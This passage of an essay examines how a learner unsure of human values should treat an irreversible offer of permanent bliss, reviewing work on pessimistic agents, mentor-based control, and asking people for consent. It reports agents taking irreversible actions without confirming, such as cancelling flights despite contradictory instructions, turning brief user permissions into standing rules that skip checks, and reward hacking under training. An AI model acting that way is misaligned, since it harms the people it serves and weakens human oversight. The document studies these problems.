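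Pessimism also needs a reference point, because rewards are relative. Adding the same amount to every option's reward under one candidate function never changes which option has the highest average. But if the amount differs between candidate functions, the worst case can change, and so can the decision. The table shows this for the offer, with values measured first from an ordinary life and then from the offer itself.

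| Option and reference point | $p$ | $e$ | $(p+e)/2$ | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary life, measured from ordinary life | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Offer, measured from ordinary life | 24 | −6 | 9 | −6 |
| Ordinary life, measured from the offer | −24 | 6 | −9 | −24 |
| Offer, measured from the offer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The learner refuses the offer when an ordinary life is the default, because the offer could be 6 points worse. It accepts when the offer is the default, because an ordinary life could be 24 points worse. The candidates and the options are the same in both cases.

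Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three reference points. Giving the starting position a reward of zero makes the robot stay where it is when it is very unsure. Giving the average of the training maps a reward of zero makes it look for conditions like those it met in training. The third choice compares each route with all the alternatives. The training average worked best in Lavaland, probably because the test maps were so similar to the training maps, and the researchers expect the right choice to vary with the situation. For the offer, the natural reference point is the person's present life, but choosing it already favours the status quo.

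### A guarantee about first times

Alice could have tested her robot near lava if she had thought of it. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent meant to avoid disasters nobody has thought of. The agent considers many world-models, each of which predicts the observations and rewards that would follow any action. It ranks the models by the probability it assigns them and keeps the most probable ones until their total probability exceeds $\beta$. It then chooses the plan with the best worst case among those models. At $\beta = 0.95$, Cohen and Hutter call the agent 95% pessimistic.

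The agent can also hand a decision to a mentor, either a person or a policy that people already trust. To decide whether to defer, it draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, in proportion to its beliefs, and calculates how well the mentor would do. It defers if the mentor's result beats its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. It always defers when the worst case of every available plan is zero.

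The two-feature example gives a rough analogy. Suppose the learner gives a weight of 0.6 to $p$, 0.3 to $(p+e)/2$ and 0.1 to $e$, with no cap on pleasure. At $\beta = 0.85$, it keeps $p$ and the average, whose weights sum to 0.9, and drops $e$. The worst case for the offer is then 15, above the 6 for an ordinary life, so the learner accepts. At $\beta = 0.95$, it keeps all three functions, the worst case is 0, and it refuses.

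Raising $\beta$ from 0.85 to 0.95 changes the outcome from permanent bliss for everybody to permanent bliss for nobody, though a designer could easily regard the two settings as much the same. The result depends just as heavily on the weights. If the weights were 0.04 on $e$ and 0.36 on the average, the learner would accept at $\beta = 0.95$ too.

The analogy with Cohen and Hutter's result is limited because their agent sees a reward after every step, which lets experience gradually rule out world-models that predict badly. Nobody can observe the true value of permanent bliss in that way, so the weights stay as the designer set them.

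Their main safety theorem concerns any event $E$ that has never happened. The agent may eventually cause $E$ without the mentor having done so first, but the theorem limits the chance of that:

$$P(\text{the agent never causes } E \text{ for the first time}) \geq 1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}$$

Here $w(\mu)$ is the agent's initial belief in the true world-model $\mu$. The proof also uses a copy of $\mu$ in which every reward is zero once $E$ happens. $c_E$ is the agent's initial belief in that copy divided by its initial belief in $\mu$. Until $E$ happens, both models make identical predictions, so no evidence can lower the agent's belief in the copy relative to $\mu$. If $\beta$ is high enough, the copy stays in the set, and any plan that causes $E$ has a worst case of zero. The agent will either do something else or call the mentor.

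The agent may need to be extremely pessimistic. If it initially assigns the true model a probability of 1 in 100, and the gloomy copy a probability a thousand times smaller, then keeping the risk below 1% requires a $\beta$ of 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter point out that the mentor could make all the decisions for a long initial period, which would raise the agent's belief in the true model before it acts alone.

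The theorem assumes that the true world is among the models the agent considers, and that these include every model a computer could run within some limit on time and memory. It also assumes that a program within a similar limit can recognise $E$ from the record of what has happened, and that rewards lie between 0 and 1, with the real ones always above 0. The guarantee doesn't cover the mentor, who may cause $E$ at any time. The full agent is intractable to compute unless the set of models is very simple, but Cohen and Hutter hope that workable approximations will keep the same properties.

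If $E$ is "somebody enters permanent bliss", a sufficiently pessimistic agent will almost certainly not be the first to bring it about. It would treat any other unprecedented event in the class the same way, good or bad, because each has its own gloomy copy, so its refusal is no evidence that people don't want bliss. The protection may also end once the mentor has let one person accept, because "somebody enters permanent bliss" then has a precedent. The designer would then have to rely on a narrower event, such as "this particular person enters permanent bliss", and narrower events may need a higher $\beta$.

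A pessimistic agent can improve on its human mentor where it has plenty of experience. Cohen and Hutter give the example of a mentor who chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, when heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives ½. The agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. Its caution applies mainly to things that have never happened.

### Looser kinds of caution

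Developers of language models commonly use a simpler safeguard. They train the system to earn reward, but penalise it for behaving differently from a model that imitates ordinary human behaviour. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, prove that the penalty gives little protection once something unprecedented happens.

A good imitator must remain uncertain about new situations. Its data doesn't show how a trusted doctor behaves when permanent bliss becomes available, so it can't rule out that the doctor would give it to everyone. Suppose it puts the chance at 1 in 1,000. The usual penalty, the KL divergence, measures how surprising the agent's behaviour would be to someone who expected the imitator's, so doing something this unlikely adds about 10 bits. Afterwards the imitator assigns a higher probability to "this doctor gives people bliss", so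 the next acceptance adds less. The total penalty for the whole policy could stay within a fairly modest lifetime limit.

In the theorem, the penalty depends mostly on the length of the shortest computer program that can describe the agent's goal and the new event. It doesn't depend directly on the amount of training data. More data leaves fewer simple events that are still new, but Cohen and colleagues show that this happens extraordinarily slowly. They compare it to self-driving car companies, which have enormous datasets and still meet unprecedented road conditions all the time. When they trained a language model under such a penalty, it exploited the imitator's uncertainty, and they describe the results as bad though not catastrophic. The experiment did not confirm every step of the theory, and they say that current systems are too weak to show the full failure. They suggest using an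 imitator that asks for help when it is unsure.

Another option is to penalise irreversible side effects. The designer subtracts points for any outcome that the agent could still have brought about if it had done nothing, but can't bring about after acting. Accepting the offer would incur a very large penalty because it rules out every other life the person might have had. Refusing rules out very little as long as the person is alive and can still accept.

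This rule addresses permanence directly, but the designer has to set the size of the penalty. With equal weights on the three functions, the offer beats an ordinary life by 9 points on average, so a penalty of 10 is enough to block it. If the pleasure score were 100 instead of 30, the offer's lead would be 44 points, and a penalty of 10 would be too small. The designer also has to decide which lost possibilities count.

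### What caution costs

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava. Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, calls this problem "blindness to success". He extends the method by having the learner ask a person questions, and proposes a milder rule that subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average reward. With equal weights, the offer has a mean of 15 and a variance of 150, so the learner refuses if the multiplier is above 0.06. The designer can adjust the multiplier, but has no evidence about bliss to guide the choice. Pessimism can also hurt ordinary performance. Cohen and Hutter cite 2003 experiments by Gaskett in which extreme worst-case planning did more harm than good.

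Ni and colleagues, whose two-lever bandit showed a penalised agent missing a better lever, argue that agents often do better by averaging over their uncertainty. Their method was about as good overall as the leading conservative ones on 33 benchmark datasets, and had the best results yet on seven. It did best where the data were poor, because a conservative agent stays close to the mediocre behaviour in them. They also prove that the averaging agent does better by a definite margin on datasets as one-sided as the bandit's. The record of human lives is completely one-sided about permanent bliss, so their argument might seem to favour accepting it.

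But it relies on the agent being able to switch back after trying something new. Suppose the familiar lever pays out half the time, and the unknown lever's rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If a single pull revealed that rate, an agent with 100 turns could expect about 62 payouts by trying the unknown lever first, about 12 more than by staying with the familiar one. If the first pull also committed the agent to the unknown lever for good, it could expect only 50, the same as from the familiar lever, so exploring would gain it nothing.

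Caution during training may even backfire later, according to Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) in *Pessimism's Paradox*. They trained three versions of one language model on AI-generated preferences between answers, with a weak, medium or strong penalty for departing from its original behaviour. They then trained each version further, using scores from three small reward models. To measure reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without getting better at the task, they tracked each version's real accuracy on school mathematics problems. Their measure of the total damage was 31.1 for the version with the weak penalty, 43.0 for the medium and 145.8 for the strong.

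This is weak evidence. Three unrelated numbers would be in rising order by chance one time in six, and all three versions came from the same model. The setting that controlled caution in the first stage also affected the penalty in the second, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of early caution.

Sahoo and colleagues' explanation also fits their measurements poorly. They propose that conservative training makes a model's answers less varied, which pushes the model into areas where the reward models are unreliable. But variety was nearly identical in all three versions, and the most conservative version's answers were the closest to the reward models' training data. Their proof that variety falls has the opposite conclusion, that variety rises with conservatism. Disagreement among the reward models did increase for the conservative versions' answers, but only slightly (2.09 against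 1.80).

Even so, a learner trained to be cautious may not stay cautious if its training continues. Cohen and Hutter's agent recalculates the worst case at every decision, an approach Sahoo and colleagues did not test. A rule against accepting the offer should work the same way, so that it still applies after the learner has changed.

### The status quo as a default

All these rules tend to leave people as they are, and *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) gives a reason to doubt that this is a neutral choice. Many critics expected safe ways of making people more intelligent to do more harm than good. The paper suggests asking them whether making everyone slightly less intelligent would be an improvement. Most would say no, and would then have to explain why human intelligence happens to be at the best level, when hardly any of the possible levels could be. If they can't, they may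 be biased towards the status quo, as psychologists have found people to be in many other decisions.

Bostrom and Ord apply the same test to improvements in emotional well-being. Suppose a safe treatment could raise everyone's pleasure from 6 to 7 without affecting anything else. Someone who objects would presumably also object to lowering it to 5, and would need to explain why 6 is ideal.

They discuss four ways to meet the challenge. Evolution may have set the current level for good reasons, though it favours reproduction over happiness. The costs of changing may exceed the benefits, as they might if everyone became four inches taller and needed new clothes and doorways. The risks may be too great, although the change could also bring unexpected gains. Finally, a very large change might turn the person into somebody else, which could be bad for the original person.

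A second version of their test deals with all four at once. In it, a chemical in the water is about to lower everyone's pleasure by a point, and a permanent treatment would exactly cancel the effect. Most people would take the treatment. Years later the chemical disappears, which leaves everyone a point happier than they were originally. Hardly anyone would want to put the chemical back to undo that gain, so it is hard to see why the treatment would have been a bad idea without the chemical.

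This argument strongly supports a small, harmless increase in pleasure, but it supports the offer much less strongly. Bostrom and Ord note that the test is less conclusive for very large changes, since the best level could easily lie between the two extremes. The offer also changes two things at once, because pleasure goes up to 30 and engagement falls to 0. The story about the water doesn't support the offer either, because people would take the original treatment to keep their ordinary lives, and a treatment that removed all their engagement would not do that. Clarke (2016) argues more generally that the test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord believed, and that they missed a way for critics to answer it.

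The test still shows a problem with withholding bliss because it is unprecedented. If a population had always lived at $(30, 0)$ and the learner had no record of any other life, the same pessimistic rules would keep everyone in bliss and treat an ordinary life as the dangerous novelty. Familiarity can't justify both policies, but permanence gives a better reason to withhold bliss, because a person in an ordinary life could still accept the offer later, while a person in permanent bliss could never leave. That reason would remain even if bliss were common, but it would be much weaker if people could come back.

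Waiting can also do harm, as the history of surgery shows. In October 1846 the dentist William Morton gave ether to a patient at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston while a surgeon operated on the man's neck. Painless surgery had almost no precedent. Crawford Long, a doctor in Georgia, had used ether in 1842 but did not publish his results until 1849. Surgeons in London were using ether before the end of 1846. A pessimistic agent in charge of a hospital, with no record of a patient who had slept through an operation and woken up, would have kept operating without ether until a mentor tried it. Each month of delay would have meant more amputations on people who were awake.

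Caution about anesthesia would have been understandable. In January 1848 a fifteen-year-old girl, Hannah Greener, died after receiving chloroform for the removal of a toenail. But doctors had far better evidence about ether than anyone has about permanent bliss. Patients had long chosen to take alcohol and opium before operations, which showed that they wanted less pain. Ether also wore off within hours, and the patient could then say whether it had been worth it. If the first attempt had gone badly, surgeons could have stopped using it.

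Respect for precedent would therefore have been a poor rule for ether, but it may still be a reasonable rule for something that nobody can leave. How much harm the rule does depends largely on the mentor. In 1846 a dentist was willing to go first, so a pessimistic agent would not have had to wait long for a precedent. If the mentor also refuses to act without a precedent, the first case never comes, and the agent keeps withholding the offer even from people who would have wanted it.

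## Deciding when to ask, and whom

A learner that withholds the offer by default can still ask somebody whether to provide it. Asking takes very little time compared with a lifetime, but it helps only if the answer could change what the learner does and following the answer works out better than ignoring it.

### What an answer is worth

In the two-feature example with pleasure capped at 10, suppose only $p$ and $e$ remain as candidates and are equally likely. If $p$ is right, accepting the offer takes the person from 6 to 10, a gain of 4. If $e$ is right, it takes them from 6 to 0. Accepting without asking loses 1 point on average, so the learner refuses.

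Now suppose the learner asks first and accepts only if the answer is yes. Let $q$ be the probability that the answer is right, whichever function is the true one. The learner gains 4 when $p$ is true and the answer is right, and loses 6 when $e$ is true and the answer is wrong, so asking is worth

$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot 4q - \frac{1}{2}\cdot 6(1-q) = 5q - 3$$

An answer that is always right is worth 2 points, and one that is right 80% of the time is worth 1. At 60% the answer is worth nothing, and below that the learner should refuse regardless of the answer. The threshold is higher than 50% because wrongly accepting loses 6 points, while wrongly refusing forgoes only 4.

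Without the cap, accepting gains 24 if $p$ is right, so a learner that maximises average value accepts without asking, for an expected gain of 9. Following an answer is worth $15q - 3$, which is more than 9 only if $q$ is above 0.8. If answers are right 70% of the time, this learner would give people permanent bliss even after they refused it, because a 30% chance of gaining 24 outweighs a 70% chance of losing 6. A designer who wants a refusal to be final has to make that a rule, because the learner's uncertainty doesn't guarantee it.

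A 95% pessimistic learner may instead ignore a yes. After a yes, $e$ still has probability $1-q$, so the learner drops it only when $q$ is above 0.95. An answer that is right 90% of the time therefore changes nothing. Cohen and Hutter's agent avoids this by letting the mentor decide, rather than treating the mentor's answer as evidence.

Asking more people raises $q$ if their errors are independent, but not if they share all their errors. When each person is independently right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right about 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%. Now suppose there is a 30% chance that a common misconception leads everybody to the wrong answer, and that otherwise each person is independently right six times in seven. Each person is still right 60% of the time overall, but even an enormous poll is right only 70% of the time, and its answer is worth half a point.

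Asking more people doesn't correct an error they all share, just as adding reward models to an ensemble doesn't correct a flaw they have in common. A shared error is quite likely here, since everyone who could answer has experienced only temporary pleasures.

### Guarantees for a learner that can ask

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies how often an agent must ask for help to stay safe. It defines a catastrophe as any irreparable harm. At each step, the agent either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do in that situation. Let $\mu_t$ be the chance that the agent's action avoids catastrophe at step $t$, given that none has happened yet. The chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether is the product of all the $\mu_t$.

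Most learning theory adds payoffs up, so an agent can make good a bad mistake by doing well later. A product is much less forgiving. An agent that is 99.9% safe on each of 1,000 decisions gets through all of them only 37% of the time. Plaut and colleagues measure the agent's regret, which is how much worse it does than the mentor:

$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu^m_t - \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t$$

Here $T$ is the number of decisions and $\mu^m_t$ is the chance that the mentor's action would have been safe. The agent never observes these chances.

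The agent also needs some way to apply one answer to another case. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization", which means that the mentor's action in a similar situation is almost as safe as the mentor's action in the present one. If the mentor would do $m(x)$ in situation $x$, then for some fixed number $L$ and any other situation $x'$,

$$|\mu_t(x, m(x)) - \mu_t(x, m(x'))| \leq L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

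Even with this assumption, their main negative result is that if an agent's rate of asking falls towards zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1 as the number of decisions grows. In that case, the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

The proof adds up tiny risks. In an example with a million decisions, the situations are spread evenly along a line divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a risk of at most 1 in 20,000. The safe action in one section doesn't help predict the safe action in the next. An agent that asks 1,000 times must guess in at least 9,000 sections, where it is wrong about half the time. It makes about 450,000 small mistakes, and its chance of surviving them all is roughly 1 in 77,000. Real situations may be less difficult, but an algorithm that gradually stops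 asking has no guarantee of that.

To get a positive result, Plaut and colleagues add the assumption that the mentor's policy comes from a known set that would be simple enough to learn if mistakes were harmless. Their algorithm gives each policy in the set a weight. At random times, it queries the mentor and lowers the weights of policies that got the answer wrong. Otherwise, it picks a policy with probability proportional to its weight and checks which action that policy recommends. Among the earlier queries in which the mentor took that action, it finds the one closest to the current situation. If that one is too far away, the algorithm asks for help instead of acting.

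Under these conditions, the regret and the rate of asking go to zero, but the guaranteed convergence can be slow. With two features, the upper bound on the rate of asking shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/10}$, so halving it takes about a thousand times as many decisions. With ten features, it takes about four trillion times as many.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the result to agents that must earn reward as well as avoid catastrophe, in worlds where some changes are permanent and nobody resets the agent. In its "Heaven or Hell" problem, one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell them apart without help. Given a mentor and assumptions similar to those before, the agent's average reward provably approaches the mentor's while its queries become rarer.

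Plaut and colleagues also start the agent and the mentor in the same place and let each follow their own path, so an early mistake by the agent still counts later. Some earlier work misleadingly judges an agent only by how well it does from wherever it has ended up. An agent that has entered Hell then gets a perfect score, since every action there is equally bad. By that standard, a learner that had put someone into permanent bliss by mistake would also have a perfect record from then on.

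### Why these guarantees don't cover the offer

Most machines would be useless if they asked questions constantly, but a learner can easily consult somebody every time it might put a person into permanent bliss. The negative theorem is therefore not an obstacle here, though the assumptions behind the positive theorem are a problem.

If each situation is described by the life on offer, the recorded life most similar to $(30, 0)$ is $(10, 10)$, about 22 points away. If the chance of catastrophe can change by up to 5 percentage points for each point of distance, then over 22 points the limit exceeds 100 percentage points and rules nothing out. The mentor's actions concerning ordinary lives therefore give no assurance about the offer. The algorithm would correctly ask for help, provided that its features capture what is new about the offer, including its permanence.

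Asking works only if the mentor can be trusted to choose well, because the theorem guarantees only that the agent will do almost as well as the mentor. If the mentor gives bliss to everyone and that turns out to be a catastrophe, both products are zero, so the agent's regret is zero. Plaut and colleagues say that a dangerous application should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid the application without one. One of their examples is a doctor who supervises an AI doctor. A doctor has seen treatments go well and badly, but nobody has seen anyone enter permanent bliss. Watching the first person do it would teach a mentor little, since someone in bliss feels no regret.

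A mentor who always refuses bliss is safe, but the agent then learns only to refuse. Plaut and colleagues mention a 2019 result by Kosoy that an agent can eventually outdo its mentor if the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. If a person wants bliss, a mentor who never accepts it has no chance of taking the best action.

The next difficulty is that the algorithm may apply the mentor's answer for one person to someone with different preferences. Suppose two people both live at $(6, 6)$, one caring only about pleasure and the other only about engagement, and the mentor accepts for one of them. The distance between their situations is zero, so the algorithm would treat accepting as equally safe for the other. To distinguish them, the description of the situation would have to include what each person wants, which is what the learner was trying to find out.

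The learner therefore has to ask each person separately, and how often it asks matters. Suppose someone who doesn't want the offer nevertheless says yes one time in ten, perhaps on a bad day. If the learner asks once a year and accepts the first yes, the chance that this person still has an ordinary life after 20 years is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. Because the learner can ask again after a refusal but can't undo an acceptance, repeated asking favours acceptance even when each answer is fairly reliable.

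One remedy is to require several separate yeses. Three mistaken yeses in a row would happen only once in a thousand times if the mistakes were independent. But someone who is depressed for a year could easily make the same mistake three times, so the questions would need to be far apart in time.

### Asking before the offer exists

A learner can ask about bliss before it can provide it. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) presents ReQueST, a system that invents situations and has a person judge them before any agent acts. ReQueST first learns from random exploration what situations look like and how they change. It then makes up four kinds of behaviour to show the person: those on which the predictions of an ensemble of reward models differ most, those the models score highest, those they score lowest, and those least like the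 examples already judged. The person marks each step as good, unsafe or neutral, the models train on the new labels, and the process repeats until the person is satisfied.

Reddy and colleagues explain the idea with the trolley problem, in which a driver can divert a runaway train from a track with several people on it to a track with fewer. In common situations, one track is empty or the train is already on the track with fewer people. Someone who wants to save the most lives and someone who thinks it's wrong to divert harm onto others would then make the same choice, so ordinary data can't be used to distinguish them. ReQueST looks for the rare situation in which they would choose differently.

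It could do the same for pleasure and engagement. The functions $p$ and $e$ disagree most about lives in which the two scores are far apart, so searching for disagreement would lead towards something like the offer, possibly years before anyone could build it. Searching for novelty is a useful backup when all the models agree because they share an error.

In one experiment, an agent had to cross a square to reach a goal and avoid a trap. It trained in the corner near the goal and then started the real task in the opposite corner, close to the trap. Standard methods could ask only about places the agent had visited, so they never discovered the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST's reward model recognised every unsafe state, and its agent never entered one.

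These experiments used simulated users that already had the correct label for every state. The 100% therefore measures how well ReQueST finds revealing questions, not how well people answer them. In a driving game, ReQueST worked best when it kept to realistic situations, but in the square it needed unrealistic ones, because only those could reveal the trap. Questions about permanent bliss would also have to be unrealistic, and Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people may find unfamiliar situations hard to judge.

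ReQueST also needs examples to build its questions from. In a test on handwritten digits, the reward model started with examples of 5 to 9 and had to handle 0 to 4. The part of the system that drew new digits had trained on all ten, so it could produce a recognisable 3 for the user to label. No system has examples of permanent bliss to train on, so a designer would have to supply a description.

Asking early still has advantages. People can take their time and argue with one another, and a designer can find out which properties of the offer they care about before anything depends on the answer. But people asked early are judging something they can't yet have, so the learner should treat an early yes as a reason to ask again later and never as consent.

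### Whom to ask

It is natural to ask the person who would live with the result. Even perfect knowledge of the population is a poor substitute for asking them. Suppose a panel established beyond doubt that 70% of people want the offer and 30% don't, with pleasure capped at 10 as before. Accepting for everyone would gain 1 point per person on average, but 30 people in every 100 would be in a state they didn't want and couldn't leave. If the learner asked each person instead, and the answers were right 80% of the time, the average gain would be 1.88 points. Six people in 100 would enter bliss by mistake. Another 14 would wrongly miss out, but they could still change their answer.

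A second person can provide a useful check. Say a doctor who knows the patient catches half of the mistaken yeses and wrongly blocks one genuine yes in ten. The average gain falls slightly, to 1.84, but only three people in 100 enter bliss by mistake, instead of six. A designer who cares most about avoiding irreversible mistakes would probably add the doctor.

Before a serious operation, a patient can often talk to people who have had it. Nobody has yet been given permanent bliss, and its permanence would limit what recipients could tell others. They would all have known ordinary life first, and could compare the two only from inside the bliss, since they could not leave it. The closest substitutes are people who have felt intense pleasure and returned to ordinary life, though their pleasure was temporary.

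Some researchers would rather rely on what people would say under much better conditions than a real conversation allows. *Indirect normativity*, a reference page from the effective altruism community, defines this approach as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for example by what a rational agent would value in idealised conditions. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's version, coherent extrapolated volition, the AI aims for what people would want if they knew more and thought better, as far as their wishes agree. In Paul Christiano's 2012 version, simulated people in an ideal virtual environment would try to work out what matters.

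Armstrong objects that these procedures could fail in ways people can already describe. The deliberators might choose a future that only looks good, give in to social pressure, or gradually turn into people whose judgement nobody today would trust. If people can describe how a procedure would get human values wrong, its output can't be the definition of human values.

Defenders reply that the deliberators can think of these failures too. They could separate off part of their group, examine it from outside, and correct any flaw that somebody can foresee. Armstrong answers that this reply would work against almost any objection, because it leaves every problem to wiser people. He thought of some of the problems himself, and he doubts that others would reliably do so, even in ideal conditions. The deliberators might also notice a problem only after it had changed them. Including a wider range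 of people would make oversights less likely but bring back the social pressure.

Critics also ask why people today should be better placed to solve these problems than their idealised successors. Armstrong argues that people understand the pressures on them now better than the pressures on a simulated future self, and that they agree more with their present values than with those a future self might hold. He would therefore settle questions about values early and leave technical ones to the successors.

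The offer makes his worry about noticing too late concrete. Deliberators with full control of their surroundings could decide halfway through that bliss was the answer and accept it themselves, and then only those who had declined it would continue deliberating.

A more basic problem with this method is that nobody can run such a deliberation today, so the learner would have to predict its result from the data it already has. If those data can't distinguish $p$ from $e$, the learner can't tell from them which of the two an idealised person would endorse. Extra time and clear thinking would help people find contradictions in their views of pleasure, but wouldn't teach them what permanent bliss is like. The person affected doesn't know either, but the learner can at least ask them and treat a refusal as final.

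### How present-day agents handle irreversible actions

Language models already send payments, delete files and book travel for people, and their developers publish rules for them. OpenAI revised its rules, the Model Spec, in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement where instructions run out, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes accounting for an action's foreseeable consequences, and supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue autonomously.

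A model that followed these rules would not give anyone permanent bliss merely because it had calculated that bliss was best. They are less clear about what the model should do once a person says yes. Providing bliss would follow the person's intent but end their ability to choose anything else. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new version similar in practice to the old one and complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to show a model what to do in a hard case.

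Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, is more specific about timing. It calls for special caution before destructive actions, on the grounds that a pause for human confirmation is usually most worthwhile just before one.

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models do this in practice by giving 17 leading models 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks. One task in each pair was safe to carry out, and the other contained a single reason to stop, such as a missing detail or two contradictory records. To pass the second task, the model had to refuse or ask for clarification. A model that always acted, or always refused, would get no pair completely right.

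The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs. On average, the models handled 80.6% of the safe tasks correctly but only 59.1% of the tasks where they should have stopped. Some cancelled a customer's flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. When the reason to stop appeared partway through a task, 74% of failures happened after the model had seen it. These models were all available by May 2026, and newer ones may do better.

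The most worrying result for the offer is that the models were no more careful when an action would change something. They stopped correctly on 58.5% of tasks that involved a real change, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and on 61.8% of tasks that involved only a request for information. Apparently, their behaviour didn't depend much on whether a mistake could be reversed. The models did worst when evidence conflicted, getting both tasks right in only 28% of pairs, and the evidence about permanent bliss may well conflict.

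Having the agent ask whenever its confidence is low may not fix this. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' reported confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only how far along the task was. Averaging over whole tasks also hid overconfidence that appeared late. Lin and colleagues argue for estimating whether stepping in now would change the outcome, not just how likely the agent is to fail. The same reasoning applies to the offer, where a learner can be very unsure and still have nothing to gain from an answer that is right 60% of the time.

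An agent can also stop asking because a user once told it to. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had models carry out small coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the model asked for confirmation, the user told it not to keep asking, and the model wrote itself a note for future sessions. The researchers then gave it the note in a new session with a simulated high-stakes task, in which checking first would have revealed a problem. Without notes, two of Anthropic's models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, acted unsafely less than 1% of the time. With notes, the rate rose to 66–81% for Sonnet and 35–58% for Opus, depending on the kind of task.

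The notes raised the rate of unsafe actions about as much in everyday tasks as in programming. Exaggeration in the notes was part of the cause. Of the 599 notes that the researchers rated, 93% were broader than what the user had said. For example, "No need to check with me" during a clean-up became a standing rule against asking. But a full transcript of the original conversation, with nothing exaggerated, still raised the unsafe rate to between 10% and 60%. Liang and colleagues tested mostly one family of models, on fairly short scenarios designed to expose the problem, so the rates in ordinary use could be much lower.

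A learner that chooses someone's music and meals for years will collect many remarks like "just do whatever makes me happy". Newsroom America reports that the revised Model Spec has a new subsection on using conversations and memories to work out what people intend. That approach is sensible for choosing meals, but for the offer of permanent bliss, a designer would need a much stricter rule, under which no earlier permission counts and the learner must ask the person again about this specific offer.

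## Wording the question without creating the answer

The wording of a question about this specific offer of permanent bliss may decide the answer. Someone asked "Do you like coffee?" can remember drinking it, but nobody can remember permanent bliss, so anyone asked about it has to work out an answer on the spot.

Psychologists call such an answer a constructed preference, because the person forms it while answering and the way the question is asked shapes it. The idea owes much to experiments on bets that Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic ran around 1970. Many people chose a good chance of a small prize over a long shot at a bigger one, but asked a higher price for the long shot when they had to sell it. People seem to focus more on the chance of winning when they choose, and more on the size of the prize when they set a price. John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson later described how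 people may weigh everything or compare the options only on the feature that matters most, depending partly on how much effort the question demands.

Most economic models assume instead that people have stable preferences and report them with some error. Some laboratory results seem to conflict with this assumption. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, write that a defender of these models might reply that an average person with enough experience will have fairly fixed preferences for common goods, so the results may not matter for everyday decisions.

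The difference is easier to see in symbols:

$$a = v + b_w + \varepsilon$$

Here $a$ is the answer, $v$ is what the person wants, $b_w$ is the shift caused by wording $w$, and $\varepsilon$ is random error. If preferences are stable, $b_w$ is close to zero and the average of many answers approaches $v$. If people construct their answers when asked, $b_w$ can be large, and averaging a thousand answers to one wording gives a very precise estimate of $v + b_w$ rather than $v$. A person may have no $v$ for the offer until somebody asks about it.

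A researcher can test whether preferences are stable or constructed by randomly splitting a group in half, giving each half different cues unrelated to the option, and comparing their average answers. If preferences are stable, there should be no gap, or the gap should close as people get to know the option; if they are constructed, it should last. Consistent answers from one person don't distinguish the two, because someone who has just made up an answer can remember it and stick to it.

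### What a noise is worth

In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) ran tests of this kind. In the first, 55 business students turned the last two digits of their social security numbers into a price. They said whether they would buy each of six products at that price, then gave the most they would pay for each. Any of these answers could lead to a real purchase. Students whose numbers were in the top fifth of the class offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Psychologists call a number that pulls later answers towards it an anchor.

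The students might have been guessing what a keyboard costs in a shop. Ariely and colleagues therefore switched to an unpleasant, high-pitched noise, which has no shop price, and played it to everyone before asking for prices. Of 132 people, some first considered whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, some for 50 cents, and some saw no number. Each then stated, nine times, the smallest payment they would take for 10, 30 or 60 seconds of it. The 10-cent group asked for 40 cents on average and the 50-cent group for 60 cents. The gap didn't close over the nine rounds, although everyone knew what the noise was like. Yet people sensibly asked for more when the noise was longer, so anyone who saw only one group's prices would have taken them for a stable preference.

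Several of their other results bear on how to ask about bliss. In an experiment with longer noises, the order of the questions changed people's prices. Those who went from the shortest noise to the longest wanted $5.56 for 300 seconds, while those who went from longest to shortest wanted $3.65. Numbers people saw early also affected their answers more than later ones did. Two groups considered 10, 50 and 90 cents in opposite orders, with a different noise for each amount. By the last noise both groups had seen all three numbers, but those who had started at 90 cents asked for 63 cents and those who had started at 10 cents asked for 45.

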